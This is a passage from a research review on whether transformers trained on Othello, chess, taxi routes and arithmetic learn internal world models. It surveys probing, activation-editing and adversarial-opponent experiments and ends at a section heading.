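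On 1,000 positions from legal play, the edited network made an average of 0.12 such errors. Without the edit, its predictions fitted the original board and had an average of 2.68 errors on the edited one. On 1,000 boards that no legal game can produce, the average was 0.06 errors with the edit and 2.59 without it. These boards are a stricter test because no training game could have led to them. The network still picked out the moves that would be legal there, so it probably works them out from the board it represents, using something close to the actual rule. If so, it has learned at least the part of the rules that determines which moves are legal, in addition to representing the board.

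When the researchers flipped a disc's color in one layer's activations, the next layer partly restored the original color, presumably from information about earlier moves that the edit had not changed. They got the best results by editing every layer from the fourth through the last.

Once Nanda and colleagues knew how the network coded the board, they could edit that coding much more simply. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the moving player's, they added the probe's fixed vector for "mine" on that square to the activations. This worked about as well as the earlier method, with 0.10 errors on average. Erasing a disc worked better, with 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73 when they left the activations alone.

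*MetaOthello* (2026) repeated these edits on models trained on a mixture of Othello variants. A probe trained on the boards of one variant could steer the model's predictions in another nearly as well as a probe trained on the second. The model therefore seems to store the position partly independently of any one variant's rules.

These results concern legal moves in random games, but Li and colleagues also compared the network trained on random games with the one trained on championship games. They changed one square at a time and recorded how much the probability of the network's top-ranked move changed. In the network trained on random games, almost the only squares that mattered were the ones that made the move legal. In the championship network, many others mattered too. Expert moves depend on the whole board, so a good predictor of them should as well. But the comparison does not show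 whether the network had learned why experts care about those squares, because a rule such as "experts avoid this corner when that square is white" would produce the same kind of pattern.

### The same tests on human chess games

According to Karvonen, the linear methods that worked on the Othello model trained on random games had given poor results on the one trained on human games. Karvonen suspected that 132,921 games were too few, and so trained the chess model on about 120 times as many. These games are recorded in standard chess notation. "Nf3" means that a knight moved to f3, but the notation usually omits the square it came from. To follow the game, the network has to work out which knight could have reached f3.

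A linear probe classified each square into one of 13 categories, one for empty and one for each of the six piece types belonging to either player. Karvonen used the mine/theirs labels, and the best probe was right on 99.6% of squares, compared with about 75% on an untrained network. A chess position is easier to follow than an Othello position because a piece stays put until it moves or is captured. A floor like Garg's would probably be high in chess too.

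The activation edits are better evidence. In 5,000 positions, Karvonen found a piece the model was about to move and erased it from the activations, leaving the game record unchanged. Judged against a board without that piece, only 40.5% of the unedited model's moves were legal, mostly because it kept moving the missing piece. After the edit, 92.0% were legal.

The results suggest that the edit did more than discourage moves by the erased piece. The edited model sometimes moved another piece to the newly empty square, which was illegal in the real game because the erased piece was still there. On the edited board, 92% of its moves were legal, compared with 85.4% on the real board, so at least 6.6% were legal only on the edited one. The edit also had side effects. After Karvonen erased one pawn, the probe read the other pawns less clearly, and 8% of the model's moves were illegal even on the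 edited board.

This result matters more for expert behavior than the Othello results do, because people played these games to win rather than to teach the rules. A network that learned to predict their moves developed an internal representation of the board and uses it.

### A contrary result from the last layer

Balogh and Jelasity (2026) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*. They trained 24 chess models on human, computer and random games, mainly to see whether an opponent could lead them into illegal moves. They also trained linear probes to read the board and tested whether the models' predictions depended on what the probes read.

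The test compared two gradients for each position. One gives the direction in which a small change to the activations would most increase the probe's error, and the other gives the direction that would most increase the error in predicting the next move. If the probe and the next-move prediction relied on the same information, one would expect the two directions to overlap. The average cosine between them was at most 0.034 in every model, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Two random directions in activations with 768 numbers would typically overlap about that much.

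Balogh and Jelasity found other signs that the models' board representation was separate from their move prediction. They trained half of the models to predict the board as well as the moves. For the model trained on 16 million human games, this raised the probe's accuracy from 97.0% to almost 100%, but the share of legal moves went from 99.85% to 99.83%. They also had the models play against an opponent that chose its moves to make the probe fail. When this led a model to make an illegal move, the move was usually also illegal on the board that the probe decoded. For the ordinary next-step predictor trained on 10 million random games, only 14% of the illegal moves were legal on that board. They conclude that in most of the models the board representation has no causal role in predicting the next move.

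But all their probes read the last layer. After that layer, the network does little except turn the activations into a score for each possible token. Suppose a twelve-layer network computes the board by layer 6 and uses it to choose a move by layer 10. A probe may still be able to read the board at layer 12, but no later layer could use it. The board and the move would then look independent in the last layer even though the board had determined the move.

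Two sets of edits suggest that this does happen. Karvonen edited a smaller, eight-layer chess model one layer at a time and measured how many of its moves were legal on the edited board:

| Layer edited | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal moves (rounded) | 8% | 23% | 48% | 73% | 86% | 77% | 57% | 43% |

With no edit, the figure was 41%. An edit in the last layer therefore did almost nothing, while one in the fifth layer worked nearly as well as editing several layers. Hazineh and colleagues found the same pattern in their eight-layer Othello model. Edits to the middle layers changed its predictions, but edits to the last two had no effect, although the probes there were 99.5% accurate. Balogh and Jelasity's gradient test could easily have indicated that the board and the moves were independent in these models too, even though edits to the middle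 layers show that the models use their boards.

Balogh and Jelasity also labeled the pieces white and black, which Nanda and colleagues had found harder for a linear probe to predict in Othello. This is probably less important, because their probes were still 95% to 97% accurate on the ordinary next-step predictors trained on the three largest sets of games, though only 88% to 92% accurate on squares with pieces.

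So the choice of layer probably explains most of the gradient result. It also makes the joint training result less surprising, because a network can learn to produce a perfect board for the probe in its last layer without changing how it chooses moves. But it doesn't fully explain the illegal moves, because in many of those positions the activations contained a board accurate enough to rule out the move the network made. Perhaps the board was computed in too late a layer to affect the move. Nanda and colleagues found that late in a game, Othello-GPT often computes the legal moves correctly in an earlier layer than the board. Or the network may have chosen the move without using the board at all. Balogh and Jelasity didn't edit activations. Repeating Karvonen's middle-layer edits on their 24 models would be a good way to find out whether the networks use the board.

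## Whether the board is computed by one procedure or many local rules

The activation edits show that Othello-GPT uses a board, but not how it computes the board from the list of moves. A programmer would write one short procedure that works for every square. After each move, it would look in all eight directions from the new disc and flip the discs that the move traps. The network could instead have hundreds of separate rules, each covering a few squares, and add up their effects.

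In 2024, a small team studied the internals of the network trained on random games to find out how it computes the board. Their best guess was that it uses a "bag of heuristics", meaning many independent rules. They looked mainly at neurons, units within a layer that each respond to a pattern in the activations and then add something to them.

### One rule on the board

Tracking which squares are empty is the easier part. *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, one of the team's notes, describes a first-layer neuron for each of the 60 playable squares that fires only when a player has just moved there. Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that copy information from earlier in the sequence, carry these moves forward. One head copies mostly from one move back and another from two moves back. The team expected other heads to cover older moves but did not trace them in detail.

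Colors are harder. A second note, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, follows one rule through the network. The letter gives the row in its coordinates, so A4 is on the top edge, with B4, C4 and D4 directly below it. If someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are not empty, the rule pushes B4, C4 and D4 toward "theirs".

Suppose White plays A4 when B4 and C4 are black and D4 is white. White flips B4 and C4. Black moves next, and from Black's side A4, B4 and C4 are now all "theirs", so the rule is right. But White might instead have played A4 to trap discs along the top row, while the column below held only black discs. Those discs stay black, so they are "mine" from Black's side, and the rule is wrong.

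The team checked what happened after A4 in 50 games:

| B4 and C4 after the move to A4 | Games | Did the rule's neuron fire? |
|---|---|---|
| Both "theirs" | 37 | Yes |
| At least one "mine" | 7 | Yes, wrongly |
| At least one empty | 6 | No |

The neuron was right about both squares in 37 of the 44 games in which it fired. In the other seven, later layers had corrected the colors by the fifth layer. Another neuron keeps this one from firing when B4 is empty.

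The rule is only a small part of the computation. At the move the team studied most closely, it accounted for 20% to 25% of the change in C4's representation from undecided to "theirs". It also works only for these squares, whereas the programmer's procedure would work anywhere on the board.

### From the board to the legal moves

A move is legal when it traps at least one line of opposing discs. Each line that a move to a given square could trap counts as one pattern. A corner has 18 patterns, with one to six opposing discs in each of three directions, and the whole board has 1,036. The team found 610 neurons that each fired almost exactly when one of a few patterns made a particular square legal. Such neurons in the fifth, sixth and seventh layers covered about 75% of the 1,036 patterns.

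"Heuristic" is a poor name for these neurons. If a neuron fires exactly when a certain line makes G1 legal, it implements the correct rule, though only for that line. The A4 rule, however, is a heuristic, because it is sometimes wrong and other parts of the network have to correct it.

The team could not rule out that the network runs one compact procedure alongside the local rules. Two of its members later helped to automate the search for such rules, in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. Decision trees that reach a prediction in at most four yes-or-no questions about the board predicted the activity of 913 of the 2,048 neurons in the sixth layer fairly well (R² above 0.7). More than half of the layer's neurons therefore still lack a simple description.

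The same work silenced the neurons that responded to one pattern and measured what happened to the move that the pattern made legal. For squares outside the central 4-by-4 area, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of positions. When a different pattern made the same move legal, this happened in only 8%. The neurons matter for the patterns they respond to, but in most positions something else kept the move's probability from falling that far.

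In *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, Maar (2025) studied how the network copies colors from earlier moves, and considers the result mild evidence against the account based on neuron rules. Copying is more general than a rule about one square, such as A4, because the same mechanism can work anywhere on the board. The evidence does seem mild, since the network still has to work out which discs each new move flips. Maar studied that step by defining separate rules, each for a particular square, direction and number of discs, and comparing neurons' activity when a rule applied and when it did not.

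The network probably combines shared copying with local rules. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) takes a similar view of a model trained on random taxi routes, and recommends looking for several complementary strategies instead of one self-contained world model.

### Arithmetic by many small rules

Language models trained on ordinary text may do arithmetic in a similar way. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four such models on short problems like "226 − 68 =". They replaced activations with ones from other problems to find the parts of each network that affected the answer. In Llama3-8B, the model they examined most closely, these parts accounted for 96% of performance, measured by the score the model gave to the correct answer. In the middle and later layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to get most problems right.

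Many of these neurons respond to simple patterns. One fires for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others fire when the first number is even or falls within a certain range. None of them computes the answer alone, but their effects add up. If the 150-to-180 neuron fires along with one that raises the scores of numbers ending in 8, then 158, 168 and 178 get both boosts, and a few more neurons could single out 158.

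Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to patterns like these. When they silenced all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on problems that fitted it fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, so its mistakes did not come from a shortage of rules, but together those neurons supported the correct answer slightly less strongly.

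The 91% figure is less decisive than it looks. The researchers chose the patterns by looking at neurons and counted a match when the overlap was above 60%. A neuron could meet this threshold and still be part of something more systematic.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) found signs of such a system in two of the same models and a newer version of a third. These models represent a number partly as positions on several dials, which go around once every 2, 5, 10 and 100, and partly as a position on a straight line that tracks its overall size. They add by turning the dials. On the dial with ten marks, 6 is at 216 degrees and 8 is at 288. The angles add up to 504 degrees, which is the same position as 144 degrees, the mark for 4, and 4 is the last digit of 6 + 8. The researchers could not find the exact step that combines the two numbers' dials,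 and they accept that this could be one of several methods working together.

The two accounts are probably compatible. A neuron that fires when a sum ends in 4 looks like a heuristic on its own, but one would also expect to find it in a network that reads answers off a ten-mark dial. On either account the addition is inexact. On all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J was right 80.5% of the time and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%.

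Nikankin and colleagues think heuristics are enough for predicting legal moves in a board game but not for arithmetic, where no single heuristic is likely to work for every possible result. The list of 1,036 patterns supports the claim about board games, because a network that learned all of them exactly would cover every way a move can be legal. No such list exists for arithmetic on numbers of arbitrary length.

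### What a network with few layers can do

Some readers of the Othello work replied that many local rules may be close to the best such a network can do. Replaying a game move by move takes up to 60 sequential steps, and Othello-GPT has eight layers. It also cannot finish the board after one move and start from there on the next, because each layer can read only what the layers below it computed for earlier moves. If the board after move 20 is complete only in the sixth layer, the first six layers cannot use it to work out the board after move 21. They have to work from unfinished boards, and rules that are usually right are a sensible way to do that.

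Another reply was that single neurons are the wrong place to look for an algorithm. A short program that loops over the board also makes many small checks, and if it made them all at once, they would look like unrelated rules.

This is a good reply if the question is whether the network follows the rules of Othello, but it matters less for how the network learns them. A learner with one rule for all lines gets practice from every line it sees, while a learner with separate rules has to see each pattern often enough to learn it. That may be part of why Yuan and Søgaard's models needed so many random games to learn the rules.

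Depth is a general limit on tracking a state, according to *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026), but some updates can be combined into fewer steps. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, proved how far this can go. A finite automaton is a system with a limited number of states that follows a fixed update rule:

qₜ = δ(qₜ₋₁, σₜ)

Here qₜ is the state after t inputs, σₜ is the latest input and δ is the rule. Othello is such a system, with positions as states and moves as inputs. Liu and colleagues define a shortcut as a network that gets every state right with far fewer layers than inputs.

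A shortcut can treat each input as a function that turns old states into new ones, and combine these functions in pairs. With eight inputs, the first round combines inputs 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on. The second round combines those pairs, and the third gives the effect of all eight. This works for every finite automaton, and the number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs. Many automata need only a fixed number of layers, however long the sequence. Others, such as one that tracks the order of five objects that can be rearranged in any way, almost certainly need more layers as the sequence grows.

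The theorem does not show that Othello-GPT could track every game exactly. Sixty moves would take about six rounds, which seems to fit into the network's eight layers. But the number of activations in the theorem's construction grows with the number of states, and Othello has vastly more positions than the 512 activations in each layer. A narrower shortcut that uses the structure of the game might exist, but the theorem does not provide one.

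### Shortcuts that work only on common inputs

By this definition, a shortcut is correct on every input, so it is not a heuristic. But a network trained on examples may learn a method that works only on common inputs. Suppose a light starts off, and a network must work out whether it is on from a record of switch presses. Instead of tracking the light through each press, the network can count the presses and check whether the total is odd, which takes a single layer. This always works if the network can identify every odd total, but it may have learned to do so only for totals it has seen.

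Liu and colleagues trained transformers on a task like this, with 100 steps and a 50% chance of a press at each. Totals near 50 were common, while a total of 90 would almost never have come up. The best models were more than 99% accurate on new sequences of the same kind, but did worse when presses became more or less frequent or sequences got longer. Recurrent networks, which update a state one step at a time, stayed perfectly accurate. So did transformers trained to write down each intermediate state, because they could then read the last state and update it.

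Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models to track the order of three or five objects through a series of rearrangements. Some models combined the rearrangements in groups, much as in the construction above. Others first computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then used a less reliable process to choose among the rest. They found no sign that any model replayed the steps one by one. Models that combined rearrangements in groups generally did better on longer sequences. Both methods did well on the training task, and which one a model learned could depend on something as minor as the order of its training examples.

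The second method can leave a model tracking only part of the state. In one training run in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026), accuracy on the exact state fell below 98% at the 9th step, but accuracy on whether the state was odd or even did not fall below that level until the 91st.

There is also evidence of more general methods. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) trained a small transformer to track the hidden states of a random source, then tested it on sequences up to 2.5 times as long as those in training. It presents the results as strong evidence of a recursive algorithm that works at any position. That may be an overstatement, because in many such sources old symbols soon stop affecting the best guess about the current state, so a network that used only recent symbols could also handle longer sequences. Using only recent moves would not work in Othello,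 where a disc from the third move can still matter at the end.

Othello-GPT seems to have both exact rules and approximate ones. A neuron that checks one line works the same way whatever is on the rest of the board, which would help explain why the network could find the legal moves even on edited boards that no game can reach. But the network's method as a whole is not exact, since *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) found that the total probability it gives to illegal moves rises during a game, reaching 7.1% at move 58. These errors do not settle whether the network uses one procedure or many rules, because a single imprecise procedure could also make them.

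The A4 rule is more likely to depend on the training games. It was right in 37 of 44 cases partly because of where discs tend to be when players choose moves at random. Strong players choose A4 for particular reasons, so the rule could be right more or less often in their games, and the later layers might have different errors to correct.

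## Whether models trained on expert play survive unfamiliar moves and routes

Strong players also avoid many legal moves. Balogh and Jelasity point out that a model can therefore learn to predict their games without learning to tell bad moves from illegal ones.

A model that treats every bad move as illegal can still play a whole game legally, because it only needs one legal move at a time. It has difficulty when someone else makes a bad move and the game reaches a position that experts would have avoided. Researchers test for this by forcing unexpected moves in a game, or turns on a route, and checking whether the model still follows the rules. A forced move is an intervention, and a model that had learned how actions change the state should still follow the rules afterward.

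### Shortest routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues took only the start and end points of Manhattan taxi rides from early 2014, then computed the shortest path for each ride on a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. The "expert" is therefore a route planner with a perfect map, not a taxi driver. Each training text names the start and destination, then lists the directions between them, such as north or southeast. The transformer learns to predict these directions without receiving the map.

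They also built two more sets of routes. For the first, they randomly lengthened the streets in 50 different ways, as traffic might, and recomputed the shortest paths. For the second, a program started at a random intersection and took random legal turns for up to 100 steps, and they listed the place where it stopped as the destination in the text.

| | Shortest paths | Shortest paths with traffic | Random walks |
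|---|---|---|---|
| Training routes | 2.9 million | 31 million | 91 million |
| Parameters | 89 million | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Top-ranked turn legal | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% |
| Merging test | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Distinguishing test | 20% | 24% | 100% |
| Valid routes, no detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 1% of turns replaced | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 10% of turns replaced | 8% | 3% | 100% |
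| Valid routes, 50% of turns replaced | 0% | 0% | 97% |

All three models did very well by the usual measures. A linear probe could identify the current intersection from the last layer at least 91% of the time, and the first model found the true shortest path for 97% of new trips.

The merging test uses two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. The same continuations are legal after both, so the model should allow the same ones. A continuation counts as allowed if the model gives every turn in it a probability above 1%. Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations from the model after the first route, and the pair failed if the model rejected any of them after the second.

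The distinguishing test applies the comparison from the stacking game to two routes that lead to different states. Some continuations are legal after the first route but not the second. The table gives the share of the shortest such continuations that the model also allowed only after the first route.

A perfect predictor of shortest paths would do badly on the distinguishing test. Suppose north and east are both legal at some corner, but only north is on the shortest path. The predictor gives east a probability of zero, which counts as a missing street. The merging test is fairer in this respect, because the shortest way onward from a corner does not depend on how the driver got there. The shortest-path model failed the merging test 90% of the time.

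The 1% cutoff also affects the results. With a cutoff of one in 10,000, the random-walk model scored 79% on merging and 97% on distinguishing, much better than the 50% in the table suggests. The two shortest-path models did badly on at least one of the tests at every cutoff.

### The reconstructed map and the detours

Vafa and colleagues had each model produce routes between 6,400 random pairs of intersections, then reconstructed the street map those routes implied. They kept every intersection in its real place and added a false street only when a route could not follow the real ones. Even the random-walk model's routes produced a tangled map, in which some streets ran in directions that contradicted their labels and others would have needed flyovers.

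That model's errors were not just random mistakes made with a correct map. About 20% of its routes on these pairs were invalid, so the researchers put random mistakes into valid routes at the same rate and fitted a map to them. The resulting map was much closer to the real one than the tangled map was. But this doesn't show that the model contains the tangled map. The fitting procedure decided where to put each false street, and a model with no single map could have produced the same routes.

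The detour results are easier to interpret. As a model built a route, the researchers replaced some of its turns with random legal ones, always leaving a way to reach the destination. A route was valid if it used only real streets and ended in the right place. When they replaced one turn in ten, the shortest-path model's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 8%.

When each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced, 69% of routes were valid. The average shortest path in the training data has about 38 turns, so the chance that a route has no replaced turns is about 0.99³⁸, or 68%. The sample was small, with a standard error of five points, but the match suggests that a single unexpected turn was usually enough to make a route invalid.

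The model may not closely track the turns it has taken. A shortest path depends only on its two ends, so a model could predict the tenth turn from the starting point, the destination and the number of turns so far. That heuristic works on every route in the training data but fails after the first detour. A probe tested on ordinary routes would not reveal it, because on those routes the same three facts also determine the current intersection. Nobody has shown that the model works this way, but it would explain why the model plans ordinary routes well and handles detours so poorly.

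Detours had little effect on the random-walk model until they made up most of the route. With three in four turns replaced, 74% of its routes were still valid. But this model was trained on random turns, so the detours were a distribution shift only for the shortest-path models.

### Othello games with replaced moves

Vafa and colleagues ran the same tests on the championship and random versions of Othello-GPT. The championship version scored 0% on merging and 27% on distinguishing, while the random version scored 98% and 100%.

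The researchers created detours by replacing some of the models' moves with other legal ones. With no replacements, all of the championship version's games were legal throughout. That share fell to 66% when 1% of moves were replaced, and to 5% when 10% were replaced. The random version's share never fell below 96%, even when the researchers replaced half its moves with the legal moves to which it assigned the lowest probability.

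A second experiment seems to contradict this. In *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2025) gave the championship version the beginnings of 1,000 random games and checked its next move. The move was legal 95% of the time on average, and 88% after 15 moves, when there are many legal moves and memorized openings no longer help.

The two results differ mainly because one is a rate per move and the other is a rate per game. A game of Othello has about 60 moves, so a model that makes each one legally with probability 0.95 completes a game with probability 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. The championship version completed about the same share of games with one move in ten replaced. So the model usually makes a legal move in an unfamiliar position but almost never completes an unfamiliar game.

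The comparison also casts doubt on how much the unfamiliar moves caused the errors. The championship version had made illegal predictions about 5% of the time on championship games it had not seen, so on average it did no worse on random ones. Its perfect record without replacements may be the unusual result, because a model that always picks its top-ranked move stays close to the games it predicts best. If every test game began from the starting position, it would have played the same game each time.

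Rohekar and colleagues also looked for a sign inside the network of when it would follow the rules. In the last attention layer, the network gives each earlier move a weight when it computes its prediction. They treated these weights as the correlations that a causal graph would produce, in which an arrow from one move to a later one means that the first made the second possible. In Othello, for example, flipping a disc can let a player trap another disc with it two moves later. Statistical tests of which moves depend on which then give a graph for each game, and a score measures how clear the graph is:

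R = H(independent) − H(dependent)

Each H is the entropy of the tests' p-values, which measures how spread out they are. The p-values spread evenly when two moves are independent and bunch near zero when one depends on the other, so a clear graph has a high R.

In both Othello and chess, legal predictions were more common when R was higher, but the average difference between legal and illegal cases was statistically significant only for sequences of 15 to 22 moves. Removing the attention heads with low scores also did less harm than removing those with high scores. Rohekar and colleagues conclude that the network implicitly learns causal structure. Their evidence suggests that something in these attention weights is correlated with following the rules. But they did not change an earlier move to see whether the later ones depended on it as the graph predicted, so their causal claim depends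 mostly on the method's assumptions.

### Whether the amount of data explains the difference

The random data sets were far larger than the expert ones. There were about 31 times as many random walks as shortest paths, and the random-walk model had 17 times as many parameters. For Othello, the random set was more than a hundred times as large as the championship set. The models trained on random data might have done better simply because they were trained on more data.

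This is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the Manhattan results. The model trained on shortest paths with traffic was as large as the random-walk model and had ten times as many routes as the first shortest-path model, yet it handled detours no better. It also processed more text in total than the random-walk model (about 8.4 billion tokens against 4.7 billion), because it went through its data five times rather than once. However, Vafa and colleagues did not train a model on a random-walk set of the same size, and the set they used had three times as many different routes.

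Othello research has no such control. Yuan and Søgaard trained some models on championship games and others on an equal number of random games, but tested each model only on the kind of game it had trained on.

Work on robots suggests how amount and kind of data trade off. Bateman, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization*, studied models that receive a situation and an action and predict what happens next. Models trained on successful demonstrations tended to ignore the action and predict success anyway. The paper measures how much the data can teach about actions by

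I(A; S′ | S) = average of D(p(s′ | s, a) ‖ p(s′ | s))

where s is the situation, a the action, s′ what follows, and D the same divergence as in the log loss. The second distribution averages over the actions that the experts take in that situation. If an expert always turns left at some point, the two distributions are identical and the measure is 0. If the expert turns left half the time and right half the time, with different results, it is 1 bit.

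Bateman and colleagues prove that knowing the action cannot improve a model's predictions by more than this amount, as long as the test draws actions the way the experts do. A model that generalizes well could still predict the effects of other actions correctly, and more expert data did help in their experiments, but slowly. On a robot arm task, training on 3,000 demonstrations plus 500 episodes chosen to reveal the effects of actions let a model predict where commands would move the arm's end about as well as training on 300,000 demonstrations did.

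These models take the action as an input, unlike models that predict moves, so the numbers don't carry over to chess or taxi routes, but the idea probably does. With enough expert data, a model can learn from the unusual actions it contains, but a small amount of deliberately varied data can help far more.

### Attacks on chess models

Balogh and Jelasity came closest to an equal comparison for games. They trained 24 chess models of the same size, using six sets of games and four training objectives. Three of the sets contained random games. Of the three sets of purposeful games, the first held 500,000 high-quality games. The second held 8 million games in which the engine Stockfish, which is far stronger than any human, played White against engines of varying strength. The third held 16 million human games from the public Lichess database, which Karvonen had also used. They mention no minimum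 rating for the Lichess players, so these games very likely include many bad moves and are expert data only in a loose sense.

An opponent played White against each model, making only legal moves and trying to make the model reply with an illegal one. Each model played 1,000 games, each starting with the first ten moves of a game from its own training set. A model also failed if it ended a game before it was over.

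The simplest opponent moved at random. These are the results for the ordinary next-step predictors:

| Training games | Games failed | Failed by an illegal move | Average length in moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 95% | 61% | 79 |
| 500,000 high-quality | 82% | 72% | 65 |
| 10 million random | 67% | 9% | 107 |
| 8 million Stockfish | 15% | 12% | 52 |
| 16 million Lichess | 11% | 5% | 50 |

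With 500,000 training games each, the model trained on good games failed less often than the one trained on random games, the opposite of the Othello result. But if only illegal moves count as failures, it failed more often, in 72% of its games compared with 61% for the model trained on random games, even though its games were shorter and gave it fewer chances to fail. So the experiment does not clearly favor either kind of data when the training sets are the same size.

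The same problem affects the larger sets. The overall rates are 67% for random games and 11% for Lichess games, but the rates for illegal moves alone are 9% and 5%, and the random model's games were twice as long. Illegal moves and wrong endings together account for only 26 of the 67 points, and Balogh and Jelasity don't explain the rest. Some of it may come from games that ran past 150 moves, the maximum length in the training data, after which many of the models suddenly became unreliable.

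Wrong endings are also a doubtful test of a model trained on human games. In the Lichess set, 70% of games end before the rules require it because a player resigns, agrees to a draw or runs out of time, usually just after a serious mistake. A model that ends a lost game early may therefore be predicting a resignation correctly. When White played the moves that the Lichess model ranked highest, the model failed in 29% of games. It ended the game too early in 21% of games and made an illegal move in only 3%.

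The size of the training set made a clearer difference than the type of games in it. Increasing it from 500,000 to 10 million random games cut failures by illegal moves from 61% to 9%.

### Stronger attacks and random openings

The strongest attack looked one move ahead. For each legal White move, it found the illegal reply to which the model assigned the highest probability, then played the move that made this probability highest. It succeeded against the model trained on 10 million random games 97% of the time, with about half of the model's failures due to wrong endings. The detours from Vafa and colleagues' harsher test, which pick the legal move with the lowest probability under the model, succeeded against the same model in only 52% of games. The random Othello version's near-perfect record under detours might therefore not hold against an opponent that searched for its weak points.

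The Lichess model resisted this attack much better, failing in about 39% of games that began with familiar openings. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that it was steering the games back toward familiar positions, so they repeated the attack from random openings outside its training data. The failure rate rose to 67% after 10 random moves by each player, 79% after 20, and 86% after 30.

They conclude that the model has not captured the abstract rules of chess. That is right if capturing the rules means never breaking them. The attack is less useful for measuring how much the model knows, because it searches for the worst case at every move. Against an opponent that moved at random, the model failed in 11% of games, rising to 50% after the longest random openings. It was plainly worse in unfamiliar positions, but even there a large majority of its moves were legal.

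Balogh and Jelasity also tested more directly whether the trouble comes from confusing bad moves with illegal ones. They trained some models on the same games but had them predict all the legal moves instead of the one the player made. The target gave equal probability to every piece that could move, and then to every square that piece could reach. This removes the ambiguity, because the target no longer depends on how good a move is.

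Training the Lichess model on every legal move in familiar positions cut its illegal moves in ordinary test games from 0.15% to 0.02%. Against an opponent playing random moves, illegal moves ended 15% of its games, up from 5%, but these games also lasted 132 moves on average, up from 50. The two versions therefore made illegal moves at about the same rate per move. The change seems to have helped little in unfamiliar positions, although the comparison is rough because the new model's own moves also weren't aimed at winning.

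The errors alone don't show whether the models track the board incorrectly or misapply the rules. Trying to move a piece that isn't there, or one that belongs to the opponent, clearly points to incorrect tracking. But two other types of error, which were always among the most common, could come from either problem. One was choosing a piece that could not move, for example because it was blocked. The other was a mixed group that included jumping over pieces and illegal castling.

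### Altered positions with the board in view

A model that receives the board directly cannot lose track of it, so its errors show more about how well it learned the rules. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained such a model with 270 million parameters. Its input is a line of text that lists the pieces on the board, whose turn it is and a few other facts, but none of the earlier moves. They trained it on about 525 million positions from Lichess games. The target was always the move that Stockfish rated best, so the model was never trained to play a bad move.

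They removed every position in which a player had more pieces of one kind than at the start, such as three queens, or two bishops on squares of the same color. Only pawn promotion can produce these positions, and they made up less than half a percent of the data. The researchers then tested the model on the kinds of position it had never seen:

| Test positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
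|---|---|---|
| Ordinary games | 100% | 56% |
| Extra pieces of one kind | 97.2% | 30% |
| Two bishops on the same color | 97.6% | 31% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% | 23% |
| Artificial boards with up to 15 knights | 90.2% | 2% |

In complete games of Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start, 99.36% of the model's moves were legal, compared with 99.92% in ordinary chess. Even in Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king, 96% of its moves were legal. In 1,000 puzzle positions with extra pieces or unusual bishops, the model made four illegal moves. All four moved a pinned piece, although the model handled pins correctly in the other 338 positions with a pinned piece.

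A list of moves seen in past games could not have produced this result, so the model has probably learned how each piece moves in a form that applies to new boards. It learned this from the best moves alone, which counts against the idea that a model has to be trained on bad moves to learn the rules. But the test checks only the move the model chooses. Mészáros and colleagues would have counted its choices as perfect even if it gave bad legal moves the same near-zero probability as illegal ones.

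The range of positions in the training data may also matter more than the quality of the moves. Every training target was an excellent move, but many of the boards must have come from mistakes by ordinary Lichess players. The model was therefore trained to find legal moves in a much wider range of positions than strong players would reach by themselves. The shortest-path model was trained only on partial routes that were already optimal.

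The model's strategy carried over less well than its knowledge of the rules. In tournaments against five weak settings of Stockfish, it scored 61% in ordinary chess and 36% in Chess960. In Horde, where it faced a version of Stockfish built for chess variants, it scored 15% and came last. Agreement with Stockfish on the opening move is a weaker measure, because many first moves are equally good, but the model's choices show that it mostly kept playing standard first moves from ordinary chess after the pieces behind the pawns had changed places. In 72% of the shuffled starting positions, it advanced the pawn in front of the queen's usual square, or the pawn beside it, by two squares. Stockfish did so in 28%.

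## Whether what was learned carries over to new tasks

In all of these tests, the models did the task they were trained on, choosing the next move or turn. Knowledge of causes should also help with other tasks. For example, someone who has learned a city's streets by planning routes can also work out which of two corners is farther north.

The history of astronomy offers a well-known example. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus. That was enough to predict the planets' positions very accurately, but it applied only to orbits. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between any two bodies:

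F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The law also covers falling objects. The two accounts predict a planet's next position about equally well, so good predictions can't show which of them a model has learned, or whether it has learned either. The same problem arises with expert behavior, but for planets we know the right answer.

### Retraining on small data sets

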